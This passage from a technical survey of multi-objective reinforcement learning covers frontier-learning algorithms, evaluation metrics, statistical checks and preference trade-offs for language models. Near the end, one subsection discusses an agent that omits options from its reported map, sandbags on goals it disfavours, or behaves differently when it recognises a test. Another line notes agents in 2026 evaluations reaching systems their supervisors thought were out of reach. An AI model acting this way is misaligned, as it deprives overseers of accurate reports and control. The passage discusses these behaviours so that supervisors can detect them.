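A supervisor whose utility function is in U loses nothing by choosing from C. The size of C depends on U. If U contains only weighted sums with positive weights, C is a convex coverage set. If U contains every function that increases with each criterion, C is a Pareto coverage set, which must cover every point on the Pareto frontier. For the clinic robot that may not randomise, the policies (10, 0) and (0, 10) form a convex coverage set, but a Pareto coverage set also needs (4, 4) and (7, 2).

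### Building a collection of policies

The simplest approach is to choose a list of weight combinations, train an ordinary single-reward agent for each, and keep the undominated results. This works with any learning algorithm, but the number of training runs grows quickly with the number of criteria. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two criteria, 66 for three and 3,003 for six. Many of the runs are wasted because neighbouring weights often lead to the same policy. Weighted sums also miss any policies where the frontier curves inward.

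Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, instead improve a population of policies together. For each policy, the program estimates a gradient gᵢ for every criterion i, which is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters improves that criterion fastest. It then finds the non-negative weights αᵢ, adding up to 1, that minimise

‖Σᵢ αᵢ gᵢ‖².

If g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1), the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined direction is (0.4, 0.8). A small step in this direction improves both criteria by the same amount. If the shortest combination has length zero, no small change improves every criterion at once, so the policy may already be on the frontier.

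The program also finds the widest gaps between undominated policies and trains the policies on either side to fill them. Each update still uses a weighted sum, but the program keeps every undominated policy it finds, including those from partway through training. A policy in a dent can therefore be kept, although the program isn't guaranteed to find one.

C-MORL, which Ruohong Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, uses constraints to fill the gaps. It first trains a few policies with different weights, then starts from a policy next to a gap and maximises one criterion while keeping the others above set minimums. Starting from (10, 0), the clinic robot could maximise deliveries to the second clinic while taking at least seven boxes to the first, which leads to (7, 2). Lowering the minimum to four boxes leads to (4, 4), so C-MORL can reach policies in a dent. A supervisor could also set these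 minimums, as in a dialogue about which criteria may get worse.

Sometimes a firm has already trained a robot for speed and only notices afterwards that it falls over too often. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, describe a method called MAPEX for such cases. It starts with one or more "specialist" policies for each criterion and the experience recorded while training them. Each specialist also has critics, which are networks that predict how much of a criterion the agent will still collect. To add a policy, the program does the following:

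1. It runs the existing policies and picks a gap in the frontier, with wider gaps more likely.
2. It finds the midpoint of the vectors on either side of the gap and scales it to length 1. The result is a list of target weights.
3. It samples recorded actions from each specialist in proportion to these weights.
4. For each recorded action, the critics estimate its advantage on every criterion, meaning how much better it is than what the new policy would do. The program adds these up, using the target weights, to get a mixed advantage A.
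5. The new policy learns to copy the recorded actions. Each action counts in proportion to exp(A/β), up to a cap, where β controls how strongly the advantage matters.

If the policies beside the gap score (100, 20) and (30, 90) for speed and efficiency, the midpoint is (65, 55), which gives weights of about 0.76 and 0.65. An action with an advantage of 2 on speed and −1 on efficiency has a mixed advantage of about 0.88. With β = 1, it counts 2.4 times as much as an action with no advantage. The weights depend on the raw scores, so the choice of units matters here too.

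Extraction requires no further training in the environment, but the new policies can only recombine behaviour the specialists have tried. Thakar and colleagues also warn that blending very different behaviours, such as walking on two legs and crawling, may give poor results.

### One network for every request

A collection of policies gives only separate points, so if the supervisor wants something between two of them, the agent has to mix policies or train again. Many researchers therefore train a single network that takes the weights as an input alongside the state. The program repeatedly draws new weights at random during training, so what the agent learns about one trade-off helps with similar ones. Afterwards, the supervisor can change the weights and see the behaviour change immediately.

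With weighted sums, the best policy still changes abruptly at certain weights. For example, the delivery robot's best policy switches between the town-centre and suburbs rounds at a weight of 2.5 parcels per kWh.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, solve this by replacing the weighted sum with a smooth version of the Tchebycheff function:

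u(y, w) = −τ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ (Iᵢ − yᵢ) / τ).

Here yᵢ is the value of criterion i, Iᵢ is an upper limit on its attainable value, wᵢ is its weight and τ is a small positive number. The smaller τ is, the closer u gets to the negative of the largest weighted shortfall.

If the delivery robot's ideal point is 50 parcels at 0 kWh and τ is close to zero, weights of 0.6 on parcels and 0.4 on energy select about 45.3 parcels for 7.1 kWh. Weights of 0.58 and 0.42 select about 44.9 parcels for 7.0 kWh. The supervisor can therefore move in small steps along the edge between the two rounds.

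Kubo and colleagues prove that this works for any finite MDP in which the agent may randomise. Every list of positive weights has exactly one best criterion vector, which lies on the frontier, and every vector on the frontier is best for some weights. The best vector changes by at most a constant times the change in the weights, as long as all the weights stay above a fixed minimum.

The CMDPI algorithm finds the best policy by repeatedly solving problems with an ordinary scalar reward. In each round, it recalculates the criteria's weights from the current policy's results, giving more weight to criteria with large shortfalls. It then improves the policy for those weights, penalising large changes from the previous policy. After k rounds, the remaining error in utility is at most proportional to 1/k. The proofs assume exact calculations and don't cover neural networks or agents that aren't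 allowed to randomise.

Another option is to give each trade-off its own policy without training each one separately. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the list of parameters for another network. The policy for weights w has the parameters

θ = (1 − α) θ₁ + α φ(w),

where φ(w) is the hypernetwork's output, θ₁ is a list of parameters common to all trade-offs, and α sets the balance between them. This gives the policies more room to differ than a shared network does. The method still maximises weighted sums, so it has the same problem with dents.

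*MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) adapts hypernetworks to graphics processors that run thousands of simulations at once. Its algorithm, MORLAX, tests a few trade-offs in many simulations each, because averaging over repeated runs makes learning more stable. In every round, it can also include the extreme trade-offs, which put all the weight on one criterion, so that the map reaches the ends of the frontier.

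### Asking for a result instead of weights

All of these networks still require the supervisor to express a goal as weights. Mathieu Reymond, Eugenio Bargiacchi and Ann Nowé removed this step in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022). Their network takes the state, the desired criterion vector and the time remaining as inputs. It learns from past episodes as if the result of each had been the request. If an episode ended with 30 parcels for 4 kWh, the network learns to repeat that episode's actions when someone requests (30, 4).

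The program then asks for slightly more than the best results so far, records what happens and trains again. After training, the supervisor can ask for 45 parcels at 7 kWh. If the robot delivers eight parcels for 1 kWh in the first hour, the remaining request is 37 parcels for 6 kWh. This resembles how an aspiration passes from step to step, but without the guarantee that the remaining request is attainable.

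Because the network doesn't use weights on the objectives, it can learn policies that lie in a dent in the attainable set's boundary. It has more trouble when outcomes depend on chance, since an episode may have gone well only by luck, and copying its actions won't reproduce the luck. The original version also works only when the agent chooses from a finite list of actions.

*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also trains a policy on recorded episodes, but on a larger scale. The policy, FP2, starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a short sequence of states and actions that suits the request. The network first trains on a large collection of good and bad episodes. It then trains on the best ones, which are the undominated episodes and those that would be undominated without them. Finally, it adapts to new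 trade-offs or a new robot using a small amount of data.

FP2 also takes a desired result as an input, but when the policy is in use, the program always sets that input to the highest normalised value on every criterion. The supervisor instead steers the policy with weights or a phrase such as "run economically". The phrases come from fixed templates, and removing them in tests usually made little difference.

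The table compares these approaches. The entries on dents assume that the agent may not randomise.

| Approach | What the supervisor can ask for | Policies in a dent | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | Any policy on the finished list | Missed | One full run for each set of weights |
| PA2D-MORL | Any policy on the finished list | Kept if training comes across them | Many policies, trained as a population |
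| C-MORL | A policy on the list, or more of one criterion within limits on the others | Reachable | A few full runs, then extensions |
| MAPEX | A trade-off between skills already trained | Not targeted | Low if specialists exist |
| Network with weights as input | Any weights | Missed if it maximises weighted sums | One long run |
| CMDPI | Any positive weights, with small changes having small effects | Not covered by the proofs | One long run |
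| Hypernetwork | Any weights | Missed | One long run |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | A criterion vector | Reachable | One run with repeated data collection |
| FP2 | Weights or a template phrase | Only if the recordings contain them | A large dataset, then brief adaptation |

### Scoring a learned frontier

Researchers usually compare learned frontiers by hypervolume. This is the volume of all vectors that are, on every criterion, at least as good as a fixed reference point and no better than some vector in the learned set. For two criteria, it is the area between the reference point and the frontier.

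Suppose an algorithm has found two policies for the delivery robot, (20, 2) and (40, 5), and the reference point is 0 parcels for 10 kWh. The first policy delivers 20 parcels and uses 8 kWh less than the reference point, so its rectangle has an area of 20 × 8 = 160. The second policy's rectangle has an area of 40 × 5 = 200. The rectangles overlap in an area of 20 × 5 = 100, so the hypervolume is 160 + 200 − 100 = 260.

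A different algorithm finds (40, 5) and (50, 9). Their rectangles have areas of 200 and 50 and overlap by 40, so the set's hypervolume is only 210. But if the supervisor needs at least 45 parcels a day, this lower-scoring set is the only useful one. The ranking also depends on the reference point. If the reference is 0 parcels for 20 kWh, the first set scores 660 and the second 710.

Expected utility is closer to what a supervisor cares about. It assumes a probability distribution over the supervisor's weights and calculates

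E_w [ max { w·v : v in V } ],

where V is the set of learned vectors. Suppose energy is equally likely to be worth 1 or 8 parcels per kWh. The set with (20, 2) and (40, 5) offers at best 35 in the first case and 4 in the second, for an average of 19.5. The set with (40, 5) and (50, 9) offers 41 and 0, for an average of 20.5. This score is only as good as the assumed distribution, and with weighted sums it gives no credit for policies in a dent.

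Many papers also report sparsity, which is based on the squared gaps between neighbouring points. A low value is meant to indicate a map without large holes, but a tight cluster of bad policies also has a low value. In Janwani and colleagues' tests on a simulated humanoid, an older method called HYPER-MORL scored a perfect 0.00 on a similar spacing measure, but its hypervolume was less than a seventh of MORLAX's.

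None of these scores measures whether the agent does what the supervisor asks, so Yang and colleagues add an alignment score from 0 to 1 for how well the results match the requested weights. In one test with a simulated hopping robot, the second stage of training raised FP2's hypervolume from 20.1 to 20.8 million but lowered its alignment from 0.92 to 0.56. A supervisor would probably prefer the version from before the second stage, whose policies are slightly worse but follow the requested weights more closely.

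### Results from 2025 and 2026

The clearest progress is in speed. Janwani and colleagues used the same desktop computer to compare MORLAX with HYPER-MORL and AMOR, a GPU-based method, on five simulated robots. MORLAX had the highest hypervolume on all five. On the humanoid, it reached 5.45 million, compared with 3.55 million for AMOR and 0.74 million for HYPER-MORL.

The paper's largest claimed speed-up, 271 times, also comes from the humanoid. HYPER-MORL took almost seven hours to reach its final score, the lowest of the three methods, and MORLAX reached that score in 92 seconds. MORLAX took 31 minutes to reach its own best result, and AMOR took 87 minutes to reach a lower one. On the simplest robot, AMOR reached the score common to all three methods faster than MORLAX, in 54 seconds compared with 144.

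MORLAX also learned a six-criterion frontier for a simulation of the humanoid robot BRUCE in about 2 hours and 11 minutes. AMOR had reported five days for a seven-criterion task with a different robot. The frontier showed that BRUCE walked faster and more efficiently with swinging arms than with rigid ones, which a designer might not have guessed when writing a single reward. However, two of the six criteria were arm swinging and arm rigidness, which are nearly opposites, so the frontier probably contains fewer independent trade-offs than the number of criteria suggests.

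Improvements in hypervolume on the older benchmarks are often small. Liu and colleagues compared their hypernetwork with seven other methods on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, using two criteria for each robot. The hypernetwork had the highest hypervolume on three. On one of these, the four-legged Ant, it scored 8.63 million, compared with 7.48 million for the runner-up, PD-MORL, and 5.98 million for separate training with fixed weights. On the other two robots where it ranked first, it led PD-MORL by less than 1 percent. Without the common parameters θ₁, its score on Ant fell to 1.39 million.

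The same paper includes a six-criterion task in which the agent moves through a tree to collect fruit with different nutrients. In the largest tree, the hypernetwork reached a hypervolume of 11,786 and PD-MORL reached 11,420. In the smallest, both reached exactly 6,920.58, although PD-MORL had reportedly found only one policy. The identical scores are odd, because adding an undominated policy should increase the hypervolume. Even if the scores are right, a single policy gives a supervisor no choice of trade-offs.

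FP2 shows a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues removed 30 percent of the trade-offs from recordings of six simulated robots, five with two criteria and one with three. On the better-quality recordings, FP2 achieved higher hypervolume than MODULI, the strongest earlier method, in 11 of 12 tests. The largest gain was 21 percent, on the three-criterion robot. Across a wider set of 36 comparisons, the median improvement was 0.98 percent in hypervolume but 29 percent in sparsity, so FP2 mostly filled gaps in the set of trade-offs instead of finding better policies.

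They also trained FP2 on five of the robots and gave it 1,000 training steps to adapt to the sixth. It did better than a network that started from scratch. FP2 may have learned something general about trade-offs, or it may simply have learned how simulated robots move. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't separated these explanations.

Kubo and colleagues ranked six methods on eight tasks from MO-Gymnasium, a standard collection of multi-criteria problems, giving each method two million steps of experience per task. CMDPI had an average rank of 1.75 on hypervolume, compared with 3.75 for PreCo, the best method by other researchers, and 4.12 for C-MORL. On expected utility, CMDPI and PreCo were nearly tied, with average ranks of 3.12 and 3.38 and margins of error of more than 0.5 on each. A supervisor whose utility is a weighted sum might therefore gain little from CMDPI's better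 frontier.

Reusing trained specialists takes far fewer samples than learning a frontier from the start. Thakar and colleagues compared MAPEX with MOPDERL, which learns new trade-offs by continuing to train in the environment. Starting from the same specialists, MAPEX reached some hypervolume levels on a hopping robot with about 100 samples, while MOPDERL needed about 100,000. Their abstract reports that MAPEX uses 0.001 percent of the samples other methods need, but 100 out of 100,000 is 0.1 percent. These counts also exclude the samples used to train the specialists.

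When training the specialists counted towards a fixed budget, MAPEX didn't have the highest hypervolume on any of five two-criterion robots. On the two-legged Walker2d, it reached 3.09 million, less than half the 6.52 million of MORL/D, which trains for several sets of weights and shares experience between them. MAPEX is therefore most useful to someone who already has the specialists. Even then, each new policy needs test runs to show how it scores on each criterion. The experiments used five episodes per policy, each up to 750 steps long, and the paper's figure of zero additional interaction for extraction apparently excludes them.

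### From simulated robots to general-purpose agents

Most of these tests use simulated robots with two or three criteria, usually including speed and energy use. The simulator calculates every criterion exactly at every step, an episode lasts at most a few hundred steps, and the robot can start again as often as necessary. A general-purpose agent that answers customers, books travel and writes software has none of these advantages. Its tasks vary much more, some mistakes are permanent, and nobody has a formula for whether it treated a customer fairly.

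Learning a frontier also takes a lot of experience. MORLAX processed about 83,000 steps per second on one simulated robot. The real delivery robot completes one round a day, so 1,000 episodes would take almost three years. Learning a frontier is practical for such a robot only with a good simulator or a large collection of recordings.

The tasks with more criteria don't close this gap. The largest fruit tree has six criteria but only 128 possible endings, so a programmer could list them all. The BRUCE experiment is much closer to a real engineering problem, but Janwani and colleagues point out that MORLAX needs the criteria in advance, and that people may want qualities such as natural movement that are hard to define mathematically. FP2 receives exact measurements of the robot's state instead of camera images, and its only test beyond locomotion was exploratory, on ten simulated manipulation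 tasks.

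## How a learned attainable set misleads, and how to check it

A supervisor who chooses from a learned map assumes that the agent can attain every point on it and nothing better. Both assumptions hold with an exact model, but either can fail with learning, and the supervisor then chooses sensibly from the wrong options. Hayes and colleagues distinguish such errors in the estimated values from errors in the supervisor's utility function. More training and testing can reduce the first kind of error, but testing the agent won't show supervisors that they have misjudged what they want.

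### Gaps in the map

Suppose the delivery robot's training found the policies (20, 2) and (50, 9) but not the town-centre round. A supervisor who wants 40 parcels a day can still get them by mixing the two policies, but the mixture uses 6.7 kWh instead of 5. The supervisor cannot detect this loss from the empty area on the map.

Gaps are hard to avoid when there are many criteria. If the attainable set isn't convex and the agent isn't allowed to randomise, two known points reveal little about what lies between them, so a program has to search each part of the frontier separately. If each criterion is divided into ten levels, the frontier has roughly one cell for each combination of levels on all the criteria but one, or about 100 cells for three criteria and a million for seven. 200 policies could therefore cover the whole frontier with three criteria, but at most 0.02 percent of it with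 seven.

A program can also miss good results because of how it explores. Reymond and colleagues' Pareto Conditioned Networks explore by setting targets slightly better than the best results so far. Each target raises only one criterion, by at most one standard deviation of that criterion among the undominated results. These small steps keep the targets realistic, but the program may never target a good result that is far from everything it has found.

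A learned set can miss most of the frontier and still have nearly the same hypervolume as a much more complete set. The frontier of one submarine task has ten points, and an older method called the Radial Algorithm found only the two at the ends. Its hypervolume was just 1.8 percent below that of the Pareto Conditioned Network, which found all ten in its best run. The ε-indicator separates the two methods much better. It measures how far the learned set falls short at the frontier point it covers worst, and it was 0.67 for the Radial Algorithm and 0.04 for the network. But an analyst can calculate it only for test problems whose true frontier is known.

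An analyst who doesn't know the true frontier can repeat the training with different random seeds. If the resulting frontiers differ, at least one is incomplete. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are complete, because runs of the same algorithm miss the same kinds of policies. For example, weighted-sum training will miss the clinic robot's policy at (4, 4) no matter how many times it is run.

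A second search should therefore use a different method and aim at the gaps, for example by maximising one criterion within limits on the others. To test this search, the analyst can delete 20 known frontier policies, along with the data behind them, and count how many it finds again. If it finds 18, it would probably find most other policies that are similarly hard to find, but undiscovered policies may well be harder.

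### Points that look too good

Test runs estimate each policy's average performance with some random error, so a program that keeps the policies with the highest estimates tends to keep overestimated ones. Suppose 100 policies are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest estimate will on average be too high by about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.125. On a scale from 0 to 50 parcels a day, that is an overestimate of about six parcels.

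Luck can even create a trade-off. If the same 100 policies have independent errors on two criteria, the expected number that look undominated is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100,

or about 5. With three criteria it is about 14. The supervisor sees what looks like a frontier and may spend an afternoon weighing parcels against energy, when every policy on it gives the same results.

Fewer test runs make this worse. A five-day test of the town-centre round has a 33 percent chance of missing the roadworks completely and showing 45 parcels for 5 kWh, which is outside the attainable set. If the program has three near-copies of this round, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one gets such a result and displaces the others.

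Predicted values can also be wrong even when no test runs are involved. Thakar and colleagues warn that a critic trained on one specialist's experience may be unreliable for another specialist's actions. They therefore train a critic for every criterion on each specialist's own data, so three criteria require nine critics instead of three. This should improve the training, but the map should still show measured results, not a critic's predictions.

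A point that looks good by luck usually looks worse when someone tests it again. Points that stand out from their neighbours or have few test runs are the most suspect. The remedy is to choose policies with one set of runs and estimate their results with another.

### Requests that copy luck

Pareto Conditioned Networks are an example of return-conditioned supervised learning, in which an agent learns to repeat the actions that produced a requested return (the total reward collected in a run).

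Suppose an agent chooses once between a gamble that gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal chance and a safe action that always gives 6. Its training data contain both actions equally often. Every run that got 10 was a gamble, so if the supervisor asks for 10, the agent gambles. It then gets 5 on average, less than the 6 it would get if the supervisor asked for 6.

More data won't help. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the agent's probability of taking action a in state s, when asked for a return g, is

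π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

Here β(a | s) is how often the data contain action a in state s, P(g | s, a) is how often the return g followed that action, and P(g | s) is how often g followed any action in that state. For a request of 10, the gamble gets a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1. The formula favors actions that sometimes led to exactly the requested return, regardless of their other outcomes.

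*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the same formula for a list of desired totals, so the problem also arises with several criteria. In the delivery robot's records, the town-centre round yields 45 parcels for 5 kWh on four days out of five. A robot that tries to meet a request for 45 parcels at 5 kWh averages 40 parcels for the same energy, even though the data seem to support the request well.

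Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, proved that the agent can reliably achieve a goal only if chance events have the same odds in the runs that achieved it as in all runs. Goals defined by return often fail this condition. For instance, the gamble won in every run that returned 10, so a win looks certain in those runs.

Their fix, called ESPER, replaces the return of each run with an average:

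1. A network sorts the recorded runs into groups. It learns to do this so that knowing a run's group tells you about the agent's behaviour but doesn't help to predict how chance events turned out.
2. The program calculates the average return of each group.
3. The agent learns to act on requests for these averages.

In the example, the gambles would form a group that averages 5, and the safe actions would form one that averages 6. Nobody could ask for 10 any more, because no group has that average.

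Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the agent wins by making a tile worth 128. ESPER won 81 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for Decision Transformer, a return-conditioned method, and 70 percent for a method that estimates the value of each action. Decision Transformer did no better with all five million recorded steps than with 5 percent of them. For Connect Four, the paper gives Decision Transformer's best average score as 0.8 in a table and 0.2 in the text, so the size of ESPER's improvement in that game is unclear. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training is sensitive to settings.

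Brandfonbrener and colleagues looked for conditions under which ordinary return-conditioning works. They consider runs of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and assume that the agent reduces its request by whatever it has already collected. If each step departs from its usual result with probability at most ε, and a share α of the recorded runs achieved the request, the agent falls short of the request by at most

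ε (1/α + 2) H².

With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible total of 10. If only one run in 100 achieved the request (α = 0.01), the limit rises to 10.2, which is more than the possible total and so provides no guarantee. Ambitious requests are therefore the least reliable, even in an environment where chance plays little part.

In some cases no request works. Suppose a good action yields 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up only a tenth of the data, and a bad action yields 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the rest. When the supervisor asks for 1, the agent takes each action half the time and averages 0.5 instead of the good action's 0.9. When the supervisor asks for 0, the agent almost always takes the bad action.

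Return-conditioning can also miss totals that the robot could attain, because it learns from whole runs. If the robot had a good morning on one day and a good afternoon on another, no recorded day has the total that both together would produce. Methods that estimate the value of each situation can join the two halves, but return-conditioning generally can't. In a deterministic example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the number of runs it needs to learn the better choice grows as 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps, so 20 steps require on the order of ten billion runs. In their experiments with neural networks, return-conditioned methods did worse than value-based ones on most of the standard datasets, but did well on one with only 25 human demonstrations, where value estimates were unstable.

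Later work has added safeguards without removing the problem. In the 2025 paper on safe reinforcement learning, the program treats a requested total as a setting and has to measure its real effect. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) addresses the theory. Yang and colleagues' FP2 (2026) always sets the request to the highest value on every criterion. That works for simulated walking robots, where chance matters little, but in a task like the gamble it is the request most likely to select lucky outcomes.

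An analyst can detect the problem by running a range of requests many times each and comparing each request with its average result. In the gambling example, a request for 6 yields 6 on average, but a request for 10 yields 5. The map should show these averages, and the supervisor should choose among them.

### When conditions change

Even an accurate attainable set describes only the conditions in which the agent was tested. In *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) measured how well learned frontiers generalize to other conditions. They trained eight multi-objective algorithms on six tasks, using five random seeds for each, though not every algorithm could run on every task. They changed the environment at random after every training episode.

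They then tested each algorithm in a fixed set of environments, many of them at the extremes of the training range. In each environment, they rescaled the criteria and divided the hypervolume of the agent's frontier by that of a reference frontier for that environment, so a score of 1 means that the agent did as well as the reference. The table gives the best algorithm's score on each task, averaged over the middle half of its results.

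| Task | What varied | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Gravity, wind, engine power, starting position | 0.66 |
| One-legged robot | Body masses, joint damping, floor friction | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | Body masses, joint damping | 0.41 |
| Grid with lava | Layout and the value of each goal | 0.37 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" | Body masses, floor friction | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | Stage of the game | 0.07 |

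The scores depend on the measure. On Super Mario Bros., the best algorithm's mean score was 0.12 by hypervolume but 0.47 by expected utility. On the lava grid, the best algorithm scored 0.37 by hypervolume but only 0.06 by expected utility. The reference frontiers may also be wrong. Where the true frontier is unknown, Teoh and colleagues pool the results of specialist agents trained separately in each environment, and those results can have gaps and points reached by luck too. Still, the losses are large on almost every task by either measure.

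Some agents seem to have memorised their training environments. Teoh and colleagues kept one Super Mario stage out of training, and every algorithm scored close to zero on it, even though it looks similar to three of the training stages. On one layout of the lava grid, an agent trained only on that layout took efficient routes, while the agent trained on many layouts wandered.

A learned attainable set can mislead partly because many algorithms keep an archive of undominated results without accounting for how difficult the environment was. Suppose one delivery policy delivers 48 parcels on a dry day and another delivers 30 in snow, when no other policy could deliver more than 20. The archive keeps the dry-day policy and discards the snow policy, which the supervisor will need in winter. Comparing policies only under the same conditions avoids this but requires more test runs.

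A goal given as weights can also have a different effect when conditions change. On a normal floor, one agent controlling the one-legged robot scored best on the standard reward when it put more weight on speed, which made the robot lean forward. On a slippery floor, it scored best with more weight on keeping the body upright. If a supervisor had fixed the weights on the normal floor, the robot would have been more likely to slip on the slippery one.

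New abilities also change the attainable set. If the delivery robot gets a trailer or further training, it may be able to deliver 60 parcels for 8 kWh. It can still use its old policies, so every point it could attain before remains attainable as long as its surroundings stay the same. But a judgement that the robot can't do something may become false. In 2026 evaluations, AI agents reached outside systems that their supervisors had assumed were out of reach. If safety depends on an agent never doing something, the supervisor needs an explicit limit and a physical or technical barrier, even if the map shows no way for the agent to do it.

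### A checking procedure

A supervisor can combine these checks as follows:

1. Freeze the policies and the map, so that nobody can adjust them in response to the tests.
2. Pick a goal or a shortlist from the map.
3. Run the chosen policies again, in the conditions of actual use, and calculate confidence bounds that hold for all the criteria together.
4. Give another team a fixed budget to beat the chosen points using a different algorithm.
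5. Keep recording the criteria once the agent is in use, and repeat steps 3 and 4 after any change to its training, tools or surroundings.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe number of runs for step 3. Scale each criterion so that the result of any single run lies between 0 and 1. The average of n independent runs is then wrong by ε or more with a probability of at most

2 exp(−2nε²).

With m criteria and K points, there are mK averages, and the probability that at least one of them is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. To keep this sum at or below δ, the testers need

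n ≥ ln(2mK/δ) / (2ε²)

runs for each point. For three criteria, one point, an error of 0.05 and 95 percent joint confidence, this is ln(120) / 0.005 = 957.5, so they need 958 runs.

| Points tested | Runs per point | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 958 | 958 |
| 5 | 1,280 | 6,400 |
| 100 | 1,879 | 187,900 |

The joint calculation matters because 100 points with three criteria have 300 averages. If each average had its own 95 percent interval, about 15 intervals could miss the true value. The calculation for a single point is valid only if the supervisor picked that point before the fresh runs. If the results are disappointing and the supervisor picks another point, the new point needs its own runs, unless the testers used the number of runs calculated for a shortlist from the start.

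A fast simulator can do 187,900 runs in about an hour, but the real delivery robot completes one round a day, so 958 runs would take it more than two and a half years. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible variation, so fewer runs may be enough if the results vary less. The number of parcels delivered on the town-centre round has a standard deviation of 10, or 0.2 of the range from 0 to 50. If no criterion varies more than that, a calculation based on the normal distribution gives about 92 runs. This calculation depends on knowing how much the results vary, and they will look steadier than they are if a rare disaster hasn't happened yet.

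Rare events need a separate calculation, because an error of 0.05 is far too large when breakages should happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. To show with 95 percent confidence that the breakage rate is below that limit, testers of the household robot need 2,995 runs without a single breakage. The runs must also be independent. If roadworks last for weeks, 92 days in a row provide much less information than 92 days spread over a year.

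A successful attempt in step 4 proves that the map was incomplete if the new policy also passes fresh tests. A failed attempt shows only that this search found nothing with this budget. It still helps the supervisor decide whether to keep searching, especially if the same search found most of the policies that the analyst had deleted as a test.

### When the agent has a stake in the choice

Whoever produces the learned attainable set may bias it if they care which goal the supervisor picks. A manufacturer might want its robot to look efficient. A capable agent that explores and reports its own options might also favour one goal, perhaps because its earlier training rewarded deliveries.

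Independent tests are good at catching exaggeration. If 5 of the 100 points on a map are false, testers who check 20 at random have a 68 percent chance of including at least one false point. They should choose the points after the agent has submitted the map, and always include the one the supervisor prefers. They also need instruments the agent can't alter, such as a separate electricity meter and receipts from the customers.

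Omissions are much harder to catch. An agent could steer the supervisor towards the suburbs by showing (20, 2) and (50, 9) and leaving out (40, 5). Both points on this map are true, so every test will confirm them. An independent search might find (40, 5) and correct the map, but that wouldn't prove the agent hid the point, because an honest agent can miss a policy too. If the search relies on the same agent, that agent could deliberately perform badly when trained for goals it doesn't favour. Training a separate agent avoids this, but a weaker one may not be able to find what the original left out.

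The agent might also recognise when it is being tested. In that case, 958 good runs are strong evidence of how it behaves in tests but little evidence of how it behaves at work. Testers can reduce this problem by making tests resemble ordinary use and by sampling the agent's actual work without notice. Even those samples can miss a departure from its usual behaviour that the agent saves for one important occasion, because the sampled work may not include that occasion.

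## Choosing trade-offs for language models

The supervisor of a customer-service chatbot might want answers that are helpful, harmless and short. Longer answers are often more helpful and very cautious ones less helpful, but few supervisors could say how many extra words a more helpful answer is worth. Researchers have applied multi-objective learning to this problem, mostly by letting the user set weights instead of picking a result.

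### How a criterion becomes a reward model

Helpfulness can't be measured directly the way word count can, so developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people, or another language model, to label which answer in each pair is better on each criterion. For each criterion, they then train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes this procedure.

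Under the usual statistical model, people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)),

where s_A and s_B are the scores. If A leads by one point, about 73 percent of judgments favour it. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. This makes a map of reward scores harder to read than a map of parcels and kWh. A supervisor knows what 40 parcels are, but a helpfulness score of 5.5 means little until somebody shows them typical answers at that level.

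A chatbot's criterion vector contains its average score on each criterion over many prompts. A criterion's name can misdescribe what its score measures. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) scores humour with a classifier that in practice rewards brief, casual replies, so a supervisor who asks for more humour may mainly get shorter answers.

Some criteria hardly conflict with each other. In a dataset scored by people, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026, *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*) found that helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in 3 percent of answer pairs, while helpfulness and brevity did so in 77 percent. They then trained versions of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, with several weightings. Every weighting improved both helpfulness and correctness, but in the main test none improved both helpfulness and brevity. The supervisor of such a model therefore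 has to choose how to trade helpfulness against brevity, but not against correctness.

### Producing a range of trade-offs

Training a separate model for each set of weights takes a lot of compute for language models too. Lee and colleagues needed 102 hours on a data-centre GPU to train Llama-2-7B for eleven settings.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, found a cheaper method. They fine-tuned one copy of the model for each criterion and averaged the copies' parameters:

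θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_mθ_m.

Here θᵢ is the list of parameters of the copy trained on criterion i, and the λs are non-negative and add up to 1. The copies start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it, so merging them can work, though it generally doesn't for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-7b with two reward models for summaries. They measured the area between each frontier and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news articles, merging scored 0.367 and separate training 0.340. On Reddit posts, merging scored 1.176 and separate training 1.186. Merging therefore did nearly as well with two training runs as separate training did with a series of them.

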